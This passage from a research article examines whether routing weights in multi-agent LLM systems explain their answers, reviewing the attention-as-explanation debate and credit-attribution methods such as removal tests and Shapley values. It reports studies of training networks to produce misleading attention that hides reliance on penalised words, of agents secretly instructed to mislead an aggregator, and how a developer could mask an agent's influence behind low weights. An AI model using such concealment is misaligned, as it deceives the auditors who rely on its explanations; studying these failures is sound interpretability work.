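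The tenancy example shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose the search agent also runs and finds the same three-month limit as the law agent. Removing either report leaves the answer unchanged because the other still contains the limit, so neither seems to matter when tested alone. Removing both, however, could reverse the answer. If the aggregator instead needs the legal limit from one agent and the calculation from another, removing either report changes the answer, so each seems responsible for all of it. Giving each agent a single number therefore requires a convention for dividing the credit, such as the Shapley value.

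*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that reports interact. An LLM read five agents' reports on a question with one correct answer and then decided. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the agents to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most of the models tested withstood one or two misleading reports, but their accuracy fell sharply at three, when the misleading agents formed a majority. The effect of a misleading report depended on how many others agreed with it.

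Longer arguments and more capable opponents also reduced accuracy, and the style of argument affected it too. A router that sets its weights from the question alone can't adjust for any of this, since the agents haven't written their reports yet. The experiment did not include routing weights, so it doesn't show how an aggregator would use them.

When agents take turns, the name on a report can also be misleading. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) describes the equivalent problem for attention in networks that read a whole sentence. The vector for each word also contains information from the surrounding words, so its attention weight applies to the word in context. Similarly, if the arithmetic agent reads the law agent's message and repeats the three-month limit, some of the influence of its report comes from the law agent.

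### Using the weights inside a fuller explanation

*Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026) uses routing weights as one part of an explanation. Its model represents a program as a graph, in which each node is a block of instructions and each edge is a possible jump between blocks. Six experts summarise the graph in different ways and give scores for "malicious" and "benign". A router selects two experts, and the model adds their scores in proportion to their routing weights.

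To explain a result, the researchers calculate how important each edge was to each selected expert and combine the values using the same weights:

importance of edge j = w₁b₁ⱼ + w₂b₂ⱼ

where b₁ⱼ is the importance of edge j to the first selected expert and b₂ⱼ its importance to the second. An analyst learns which parts of the program mattered, which is more informative than a list of experts. The formula also matches the way the model adds up the experts' scores, so it is a sensible explanation of the result as long as the weights stay fixed.

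It has two weaknesses. The researchers optionally rescale each expert's edge values to a common range, which makes experts easier to compare but discards the size of their outputs. In the example with agents A and B, rescaling would give A 70% of the explanation, although B supplied 90% of the total. The formula also ignores the weights' dependence on the graph. Suppose deleting an edge changes the weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5 but leaves the outputs at 0.1 and 2.0. The total rises from 0.67 to 1.05, yet the formula gives the edge an importance of zero because the deletion affected only the router.

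The researchers tested their explanations by deleting the most important edges to see whether the prediction changed, and by keeping only those edges to see whether it stayed the same. Of the five versions of the model they tested, the one with two experts and a penalty for uneven use did best. But each version is a different model with its own explanations, so these results don't show whether the weights make an explanation more faithful. Testing that would require keeping the model fixed and comparing explanations that use the real weights, equal weights and shuffled weights, and the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

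The accuracy figures don't suggest that the learned weights carry much information either. The version with two experts classified 93.59% of test programs correctly, one that weighted all six experts equally reached 92.31%, and one with softmax weights for all six reached 89.10%. The percentages imply a test set of 156 programs, so the first version classified only two more programs correctly than the second. The paper also makes the mistake of interpreting one expert's higher average weight as a "stronger contribution to the final decision process" without considering the size of that expert's outputs, which its own formula includes.

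### How faithful is faithful enough?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that partial explanations are not good enough when a decision can seriously affect someone's life. She reasons that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong, and so can't trust it in any particular case. She recommends models that people can understand directly, and denies that they are necessarily less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well.

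Rudin mainly criticizes explanations that come from a second model imitating the first, whereas a routing weight in a weighted sum is part of the original computation. Her objection becomes relevant when someone uses the weights to explain an answer that an LLM wrote, because the weights leave out most of the process that produced it. She also notes that knowing which part of an image a classifier uses doesn't reveal how it uses that part. For one photograph of a dog, the maps highlighting the parts used for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were almost identical. Similarly, a weight of 0.67 for the law agent is equally compatible with the answers "the landlord may demand this deposit" and "the landlord may not".

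*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) shows what Rudin's approach could look like in a system with a router. The router assigns each case to a single simple expert, such as a linear formula. If the router is also a simple model, a person can follow both the choice of expert and the prediction. If the router is a neural network, the prediction still has an exact formula, but the choice of expert remains unexplained. On 15 datasets of tables and time series, the approach was about as accurate as neural networks. In a retail task, however, a version that could also use a neural network sent only about 40% of cases to simple experts while maintaining its accuracy. An LLM that reads reports and writes an answer has no comparable formula, so Rudin's standard would exclude most multi-agent LLM systems from high-stakes decisions.

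Others accept explanations that are good enough for a stated purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg take this view, but warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other, and cite attention as a mechanism people trusted too early. Tutek and Šnajder contrast Rudin with Lipton (2016), who thinks people can trust a model that makes mistakes if humans would make the same ones. Chaszczewicz concludes from the history of saliency maps and attention that no method is reliable for every task, so developers have to test an explanation for the task at hand.

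The two positions conflict less once it is clear what the weights are used for. An engineer looking for a fault can work with weights that point to the right component nine times out of ten, because checking a wrong lead takes little time. A tenant or a rejected job applicant sees only one decision and can't tell whether the weights are wrong about it. In their case, Rudin's argument is convincing, and routing weights alone are not enough.

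### Conditions for each decision

A weight helps to explain the router's choice of agents if an auditor can use it to recompute that choice. The auditor also needs the selection rule and a record of anything else that affected the selection, such as a random draw. Recomputing the choice explains how the weights led to it. To explain why the router gave the law agent more weight, the developer must also identify which features of the question raised that weight, and show that changing them changes the weight as predicted.

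A weight must meet stricter conditions to explain the final answer. It has to affect the answer itself, not only which agents run, and the explanation has to combine it with the agent's output, including the sign. The agents' effects also need to be roughly additive, and little of the answer can come from other sources, such as the aggregator's own knowledge. A weighted sum of numbers can meet these conditions by design if the explanation takes the weights as given. If an LLM writes the answer, the developer has to show by experiment that reports from agents with higher weights change the answer more. The experiment must cover the kind of question the claim is about, and the weights must match the measured effects closely enough for the intended use.

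## What did the dispute over attention weights settle?

Starting in 2019, before they argued over routing weights, researchers disputed whether a heatmap of attention weights explains a network's prediction. They never agreed on a yes or no, but they found out what makes attention weights misleading and designed tests that others could reuse.

### The case against attention

By 2019, many papers presented attention weights as evidence of how a network reasons. This assumes that words with large weights are responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace, one of whom had used attention weights this way himself, wrote in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested the assumption.

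In Jain and Wallace's main network, an encoder turns each word into a vector, an attention layer adds up the vectors in proportion to their weights, and an output layer turns the sum into a prediction. The recurrent encoder reads the text word by word, in both directions, and carries information from each word to the next. For comparison, they also used a simple encoder that converts each word separately. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles by topic, detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about a text.

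If attention weights explain predictions, they reasoned, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used two such measures. The gradient shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out measure is the change in the output after deleting the word. For each text, they ranked the words by attention and by the other measure, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

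τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and a τ of 0 means no relationship. At 0.37, the rankings agree on the order of about 69% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The table gives the average τ for five tasks, with a range where the two classes differ.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, simple encoder |
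|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

With the recurrent encoder, attention agreed only weakly with either measure. Jain and Wallace didn't treat the two measures as ground truth, and they acknowledged that unimportant words could add noise to the rankings. But on almost every dataset the two measures agreed with each other more closely than attention agreed with either, which noise alone wouldn't explain.

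They also expected different weights to lead to different predictions. To test this, they kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. In one film review, the largest weight was on "waste", and the network put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights typically changed this by only 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts, even when one word had a very large weight. The main exception was patients the network classified as diabetic, probably because those classifications depend on a few telling words.

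In their best-known experiment, they searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. For classification, the problem was:

maximise D(new weights, original weights), subject to |new prediction − original prediction| ≤ 0.01

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and 0.69 for sets with no words in common. For many texts, the search came close to that maximum. In the film review, the new weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the prediction was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both be mainly responsible, so neither heatmap should be presented as the reason.

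For example, suppose three words push a prediction by −3, −3 and 0. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a total of −2.7, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, because the first two words have the same effect. Yet the two heatmaps look quite different.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently tried an easier test. They asked only whether attention identifies the important vectors among those that enter the attention layer, not the important words in the original text. Their networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to one.

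"Is Attention Interpretable?" first tested networks whose final attention layer weights whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that the weights reflect each sentence's importance. But in 84% to 90% of test cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. One likely reason is redundancy, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each identify the topic.

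Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one at a time, largest weight first, until the decision changed. A good ranking of importance should need few removals. They compared attention with a random order, with the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and with the product of weight and gradient. Attention usually beat the random order. But in all 16 networks with an encoder that mixes information between words or sentences, the gradient needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Even when attention needed fewer removals, it often still needed too many to be a useful explanation. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

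### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention weights with other measures of importance but rejected their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layer that computes them and picked new ones for each text separately. No trained network had produced these new weights. An average IMDB review has 179 words and the prediction is a single number, so it would be surprising if only one set of weights led to it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

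"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests and ran them on networks with a recurrent encoder. The simplest is to train the network with equal weights for all words. On two sets of news articles, this lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. The paper excluded both datasets from the later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This filter is sensible, but it shows only that a network can learn the task without attention. A network trained with attention may still use its weights.

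Next, they trained the same network eight times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short film reviews, the weights were quite stable. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between runs, so it's less impressive that a search can find different weights for the same patients.

They also used the learned weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't improve its performance. The table shows the F1 scores, with the recurrent network in the first two rows for comparison.

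| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

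The simple network did better with the recurrent network's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent network's weights carry information about which words matter for the task.

The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test, which addresses their main objection to the earlier search. Instead of choosing weights separately for each text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to copy the first one's predictions while using different attention weights:

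loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in weights

A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the weights differ from the original network's. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries whose weights diverged from the original's by more than 0.4 on average, with practically the same F1. Larger differences were harder to get on some datasets. For diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, but for IMDB it was still 0.905 at a divergence of 0.615. They called the earlier results a considerable exaggeration but conceded that attention can be easy to manipulate. They also pointed out that the adversaries' weights were poor guides for the simple network, except on the anaemia data.

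This last argument is the weakest part of the reply, because an adversary may itself use weights that are useless to another network. The guide test measures whether weights highlight words that are informative about the task, but an explanation of a particular network also has to show what that network relied on. Tutek and Šnajder raised two other doubts about the adversary. Because it is trained to copy the first network's predictions, including its mistakes, it probably also learns similar patterns and weights, which makes large differences in weights look rarer than they are. And unless someone knows which words could justify a prediction, a large difference might only mean that the adversary used other words that also justify it.

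The two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that a prediction can have several plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that their own adversarial models should give pause to anyone who expects one true, faithful interpretation from attention. They still disagreed about the standard. Other possible heatmaps are a problem if an explanation has to identify what was responsible for the output, but not if it only has to be one reasonable account.

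### Training attention to mislead

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed that a developer can deliberately produce misleading attention weights. They trained networks on ordinary tasks but added a penalty for attention to certain words. In one task, the network read a short biography and predicted whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. They penalized attention to words such as "she" and "Mr", which the data made useful for the prediction.

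In most cases, the attention on the penalised words fell almost to zero, while accuracy hardly changed. The networks were more accurate than networks that never saw those words, so they were still using them. The exception was a task in which the penalised words made up a whole film review and the rest of the text was an unrelated sentence. On that task, the smaller networks lost accuracy, but BERT did not.

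These networks meet Wiegreffe and Pinter's demand for weights that a trained network actually produces. They don't show that ordinary training leads to such weights, since nothing in ordinary training rewards hiding a word. But an auditor who receives only a heatmap can't know whether the network was trained with such a penalty.

### Why simple encoders did better

Pruthi and colleagues also found how the networks got around the penalty. They trained networks to identify a person's gender from a biography, then set the remaining attention on the gendered words to zero. The recurrent network was still right more than 99% of the time because its encoder had already copied the information from those words into the vectors of their neighbours. A network without such an encoder fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, because it couldn't pass information between words. It had instead compensated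 for the low weights by making the vectors of the gendered words longer.

The same leak explains much of the earlier evidence, since after a recurrent encoder each attention weight applies to a word in context, not to the word alone. With Jain and Wallace's simple encoder, each vector represents only one word, and τ was much higher. Part of the increase comes from the calculation itself, because with the weights fixed, a word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. But agreement with the leave-one-out measure, which doesn't contain that factor, also rose, by about 0.375 on average.

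Serrano and Smith saw the same pattern. In networks without an encoder, it took far fewer removals to change the decision, and attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient or better. In networks whose encoder mixed only neighbouring words, decisions changed after fewer removals than with a recurrent encoder, especially when attention was over single words.

This suggests keeping each vector close to its own word as a remedy. Tutek and Šnajder tried several ways to do this, such as adding the original word vector to the encoder's output or making the network predict hidden words as an extra task. They concluded that such training makes attention a more credible explanation of recurrent networks.

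Even with a simple encoder, attention weights lack a sign, so they don't show whether a part of the input counted for or against the prediction. Liu and colleagues brought this problem into the dispute in 2022 with their faithfulness violation test, which caught heavily weighted parts of the input that counted against the prediction. Four established measures of faithfulness didn't detect such errors, giving explanations about the same scores whether or not the top-ranked part of the input worked in the wrong direction.

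Multiplying attention by the gradient had removed most of these errors, so Liu and colleagues tested whether the gradient's sign or its size was responsible. The table shows how often the error occurred with each ranking.

| Ranking | Yelp reviews | News articles | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
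| Attention × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

They emphasise the sign, but the size alone helped at least as much, even though, like attention weights, it can't be negative. So the missing sign is only part of the problem. Attention also often ranks the wrong part of the input highest.

### Attention in large language models

The networks in the 2019 dispute mostly had a single attention layer close to the output. A large language model has many components called attention heads, each with its own set of weights. Even LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model, has 512 heads, so there is no single heatmap to argue over. Each layer also mixes information between tokens, as the recurrent encoders in the earlier networks did.

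Much of the attention goes to tokens with little content. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads in widely used models, even though it may only mark the start of the text. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, correct for this by including the vector that each weight multiplies:

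contribution = attention weight × (length of the token's vector / length of the output vector) × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is positive if the token pushes the output in its final direction and negative if the token pushes against that direction. The contributions to an output sum to 1, but some can be negative and others greater than 1, like the shares of agents A and B when they disagreed.

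They tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They removed the tokens that each measure ranked highest and checked how much worse the model became at predicting text, then did the same with the tokens ranked lowest. Their own measure did best throughout, and raw attention did worst. Removing attention sinks would have put attention at a particular disadvantage, so the main comparison kept them all, which means the sinks don't explain the result.

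Raw attention can still be useful if someone first checks which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, wanted to predict how much less likely a model's answer would become without a particular part of its input. Averaging the attention over all heads gives good predictions for some models and very poor ones for others. They therefore gave each head its own coefficient:

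score of a passage = θ₁ × attention from head 1 + θ₂ × attention from head 2 + …

To find the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples, removed random parts of each input 32 times and fitted the coefficients to the measured effects of these removals. In one example, a model had to find a player's shortest field goal in a football report. One head attended to the distances of his three field goals, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while others attended to seemingly unrelated words. The fitted coefficients give more weight to heads like the first.

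The method needed no further removals for new inputs, and it was about as accurate as methods that use dozens of removals for every answer. It also beat average attention for all three models tested. The 64,000 training runs are needed only once for each model, and the coefficients also worked fairly well on other kinds of text. So attention weights contain information about influence, but learning to interpret them took thousands of removal experiments.

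Intervening directly on attention gives a less clear result. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation marks by 16% to 24% in models with up to 3 billion parameters. This had no effect on the behaviour of two models. A third showed signs of getting worse, and in a fourth the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They conclude that average attention describes a model's processing without controlling it. That seems too general, because they changed the attention on only one class of tokens, used two random seeds for some models, and confirmed the increase only over a distance of five tokens. The experiment still shows that a clear shift in attention can leave a model's behaviour much the same.

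*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models that had been told to avoid a particular word. When a model had a strong tendency to use the word, its average attention to the word's mention in the instruction was 0.011 when it used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Someone looking at a heatmap could not have told whether the model had followed the instruction. The paper describes attention weights as "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information use".

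*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still describes the direct use of attention weights as debated. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that raw or averaged weights are not reliable evidence of what influenced an output. The weights become much more informative when they are combined with the vectors or gradients, or calibrated against removals. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) recommends extreme care when drawing conclusions from attention, but notes that the weights can reveal a problem if someone already knows which parts of the input the model should focus on.

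### What carries over to routers

None of these experiments involved a router choosing among agents, so their relevance depends on how similar the mechanisms are. Many routers use the same softmax, and it is just as tempting to read a high weight as the cause of a decision. Redundancy is also a problem for routers, because two agents that report the same fact are as interchangeable as two words that have the same effect on a prediction.

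Wiegreffe and Pinter would probably have used the test with equal weights to exclude MIRAGE-VC, the system for venture-capital forecasts, from the debate, because it did almost as well with fixed weights. How much the weights matter may depend on the task. According to *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), attention weights were essential to explaining the model's reasoning in tasks with two related texts, such as a question and a passage, where the network has to pick out what is relevant to the question. By analogy, routing weights should matter most when the agents have very different skills and only some of them can help.

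One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections is weaker for routers. They argued that separating attention weights from the rest of the network is artificial because the parts were trained together. But most agents are already trained when a developer connects them to a router. The arithmetic agent does the same calculation whatever weight it receives, so changing its weight is a more natural experiment. One can still ask whether the router would ever produce that weight.

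Having few agents also helps, at least in a weighted sum. The weights of n agents must sum to one, so n − 1 of them can be chosen freely. Keeping a single-number output fixed leaves n − 2 degrees of freedom. Attention over a 179-word review has 177, which explains why it's so easy to find alternative attention weights. With two agents, there are none. If agents A and B have outputs of 0.1 and 2.0, only weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a total of 0.67.

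This advantage disappears with a third agent. If agent C outputs 1.0, weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 on A, B and C give 0.67, and so do weights of about 0.37, 0 and 0.63. The brightest square in a heatmap would be A for the first set and C for the second. Two agents with identical outputs can also share their weight in any proportion without changing the result. If only the final yes or no matters, any weights that make the weighted sum positive give "yes".

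It is easier to rule out the influence of a switched-off agent than that of a word with no attention. Pruthi and colleagues' recurrent network could use a word with a weight of zero because its encoder had already passed the word's information on. An agent that never ran has written no report, so there is nothing to pass on. In the tenancy example, if the log shows that the search agent was off throughout, its report contributed nothing to the answer. The agent must have been off for the whole run, because a message from an earlier turn can still influence later agents. The log can't show that an agent contributed just because it ran, since an agent that ran may also have contributed nothing.

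Agents that run in parallel and don't read each other's reports resemble the simple encoder, because each report reflects only one agent's work. When agents take turns and read earlier messages, the system is more like a recurrent network. A developer could then hide an agent's influence much as Pruthi and colleagues hid a word's. For example, an agent that reads an applicant's age could get a very low weight in the final vote, while a highly weighted agent reads that agent's message and repeats its conclusion.

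Interventions are also easier to define for agents than for words. Deleting a word can leave a sentence unlike anything the network saw in training, so a change in the output may reflect the damaged sentence instead of the missing information. Because of this problem, Liu and colleagues averaged results from three ways of removing inputs. An aggregator that regularly receives reports from different subsets of agents should cope better with a missing report. But random variation in an LLM's answers can still make a single comparison misleading.

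The case for routing weights as explanations is weaker in one respect than the case for attention weights. Everyone in the 2019 dispute agreed that the network computed its prediction from vectors multiplied by the attention weights. When an LLM reads the agents' reports, routing weights have no such fixed role in computing the answer.

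## How is an agent's contribution to the answer measured?

A developer measures an agent's contribution by changing something about the agent, running the system again and comparing the results. The developer can remove the agent, replace its report, or average its effect over all possible groups of agents. These methods can give very different numbers for the same agent, so routing weights may agree with one method and contradict another.

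### Removing an agent

A removal test compares the system's accuracy on a set of questions with and without one agent, so testing n agents takes n + 1 runs per question. The result shows how much accuracy the system would lose if the developer deleted that agent. Pei and colleagues ran this test on the three sources of evidence in MIRAGE-VC, and Commander-GPT reports the same test for its sarcasm agents.

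Suppose a system has three agents, A, B and C, and a developer has measured its accuracy with every combination of them. With no agents, the aggregator answers alone.

| Agents | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 62 | 60 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 73 | 75 |

Removing one agent at a time understates the contributions of A and B because they largely duplicate each other, so when one is missing, the other makes up for it. Removing A lowers accuracy by 2 points (from 75 to 73), removing B by 1 and removing C by 12, which makes C seem responsible for almost all of the improvement. Yet A alone adds 12 points to the aggregator's accuracy, and C alone adds only 8. Removing both A and B lowers accuracy by 17 points, although their separate losses add up to only 3. A developer who deleted both because each seemed dispensable would lose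 most of the system's advantage over the aggregator alone.

### Averaging over all groups

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, takes such overlaps into account. Imagine that the agents join the system one at a time, and each receives credit for the change in accuracy when it joins. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

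φᵢ = sum over all groups S without agent i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the accuracy with the agents in group S, |S| is the number of agents in that group, and n is the total number of agents. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the agents in S join before agent i. Three agents can join in six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
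|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| C, A, B | 16 | 1 | 8 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| Average | 7.8 | 6.3 | 10.8 |

Every row adds up to 25 points, the system's total gain over the aggregator alone, so the unrounded averages do too. The removal test uses only the orders in which an agent joins last. When A or B joins last, its duplicate is already present, so both look unimportant in that test and the three removal losses add up to only 15 points.

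Solo accuracy uses only the orders in which an agent joins first. It ranks A highest, with a gain of 12 points, while Shapley values and removal losses both rank C highest. Li and colleagues train their router on solo performance, so a router like theirs would tend to favour A. Its weights could accurately reflect solo accuracy and still conflict with both other measures. Those two measures also differ in the size of the shares they assign to A, B and C: the Shapley values are 0.31, 0.25 and 0.43 of the total, and the removal losses are 0.13, 0.07 and 0.80.

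The Shapley value is a rule for sharing credit and doesn't measure how much the system would lose without a given agent. A's value is 7.8 points, but the system would lose only 2 points without A. The average also includes groups that the router might never choose, such as B alone.

The number of groups doubles with each additional agent. Ten agents form 1,024 groups, whereas removing each agent once takes only 11 runs. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compares exact Shapley values with removal tests on 50 medical questions, using three agents that each solved a separate part of the problem. The Shapley values took an average of 95.9 model calls per question, and the removal tests took 54.8. The two rankings of the agents had a Kendall's τ of 0.575, meaning they agreed on roughly four out of five pairs. Removal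 is therefore a usable but rough substitute for exact Shapley values, even when the agents work independently.

### Replacing a report

Removing an agent removes its report, but it can also shift the agent's weight to the others and change what later agents write. To isolate the report's effect, the developer keeps the routing and all other reports fixed and replaces only the text that the aggregator receives from that agent.

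In the tenancy example, the developer could replace the law agent's report of the three-month limit with a neutral one, such as "no relevant rule found". If the aggregator still answers that the limit is 2,700 euros, it can get the rule from elsewhere, perhaps its training. The developer could also change the limit in the report to four months' rent, or 3,600 euros. An aggregator that relies on the report should then answer that the landlord may demand 3,000 euros.

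The neutral report shows what the answer loses without the agent's information, while the altered report shows whether the answer follows the report's content. A neutral report, like removal, can miss an agent's influence if another agent states the same rule. An aggregator may also reject an altered report because it contradicts the model's prior knowledge, even though it would have accepted the true one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), which compares methods of assigning credit, notes that changing the default replacement also changes the quantity a developer is estimating.

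Replacing a message takes little computation when the agents work in parallel, because only the aggregator has to run again. When they take turns, everything after the replaced message has to run again too. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a method called C3. C3 returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitutes another message the same agent could have written, and lets the remaining agents finish. It then compares the average result for each message with the average for its alternatives. The comparison is unbiased if the log contains everything that affects the rest of the run.

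C3 lets the later routing respond to the new message, so it measures the message's total effect. To measure the effect under the original routing, a developer would also have to keep the later choices of agents the same. C3 also compares a message only with what the agent would otherwise have written, so an agent that produces the same excellent report every time would get zero credit, even though the system might fail without it.

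### What can distort the results

Removing an agent's report, like deleting a word, can give the aggregator an unfamiliar input, so accuracy could fall even if the report was useless. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They deleted the pixels that an explanation ranked most important and retrained the network on the altered images before measuring its accuracy. If accuracy still fell, the deleted pixels contained information that the network couldn't get from the remaining pixels.

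But retraining produces a different network, which may have learned to use other pixels, so the test shows which information the task requires rather than what the original network relied on. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) recommends training the model on incomplete inputs so that they are already familiar when the test begins. A developer could do the same with an aggregator by leaving out random reports during training. This is harder with a commercial LLM that the developer can't retrain. Replacing a missing report with a neutral one may help in that case, because the aggregator still receives the expected number of reports.

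Chen, Sun and colleagues prove that when later agents read an agent's message, deleting it changes their inputs by an amount that more runs cannot reduce. C3 avoids this problem by replacing the message only with ones that the agent might have written.

More runs reduce the effect of random variation in the LLMs' answers. Chen, Sun and colleagues ranked alternative messages in a two-agent system by running the system to the end 16 times with each one. When they repeated the procedure, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.73. A ranking based on four runs per message had a correlation of 0.69 with a 16-run ranking, so the extra runs added little. A model trained to predict the results without running the system reached only 0.29.

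Fixing the random choices doesn't remove all of the variation. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, estimated how much individual tokens contributed to a model's answers to mathematics problems, then sent the same requests again with the same random seeds. Between 9% and 23% of the relevant estimates changed sign or, more often, moved to or from zero. They changed because the server rounds intermediate results differently depending on how it groups the requests. Software that makes the calculation independent of the grouping eliminated the differences. Matteson chose tokens about which the model was nearly undecided, so whole reports may be less sensitive.

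Measuring an agent's effect on accuracy also differs from measuring its effect on one answer. Suppose the developer of the system with agents A, B and C tested it on 500 questions. A's removal loss of 2 points is a net loss of 10 correct answers, but A might have corrected 30 answers and spoiled 20. In that case, A affected at least 50 answers, and the standard error of the loss would be about 1.4 points, so the 2-point loss could also be due to chance.

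A routing heatmap usually shows one set of weights per question, so it is fairest to compare each agent's weight with its effect on that question's answer. In the tenancy example, the developer could run the aggregator 20 times with the law agent's report and 20 times with a neutral one. If the aggregator rejects the landlord's demand 19 times with the law agent's report and 9 times with the neutral one, the law agent's report raises the probability of that answer by about 50 percentage points. The same calculation works for wrong answers, because a report can be the main cause of a mistake.

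### Credit for LLM agents in practice

Most recent work on assigning credit to LLM agents aims to train them by rewarding each agent according to its contribution. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes dividing the system's reward according to Shapley values, which are negative for agents that reduce performance. Others think Shapley values require too much computation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instead assesses each agent by removing its contribution while keeping the other agents fixed. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), agents estimate their own contributions and bargain over the reward, because direct measurement is difficult in complex tasks. The shares they negotiate are weak evidence of what each agent contributed.

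Methods described as "Shapley" don't always compute Shapley values. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a "Shapley credit-based" method for a planner and several workers. It describes the full calculation as intractable and instead uses a removal test, which compares the reward with and without each worker. Under this test, agents A, B and C would receive 2, 1 and 12 instead of their Shapley values of 7.8, 6.3 and 10.8. The planner receives a fixed fraction of the workers' average positive credit, so its own contribution isn't measured. These shortcuts may be good enough for training, which averages over many runs, but they are weaker evidence about a single answer.

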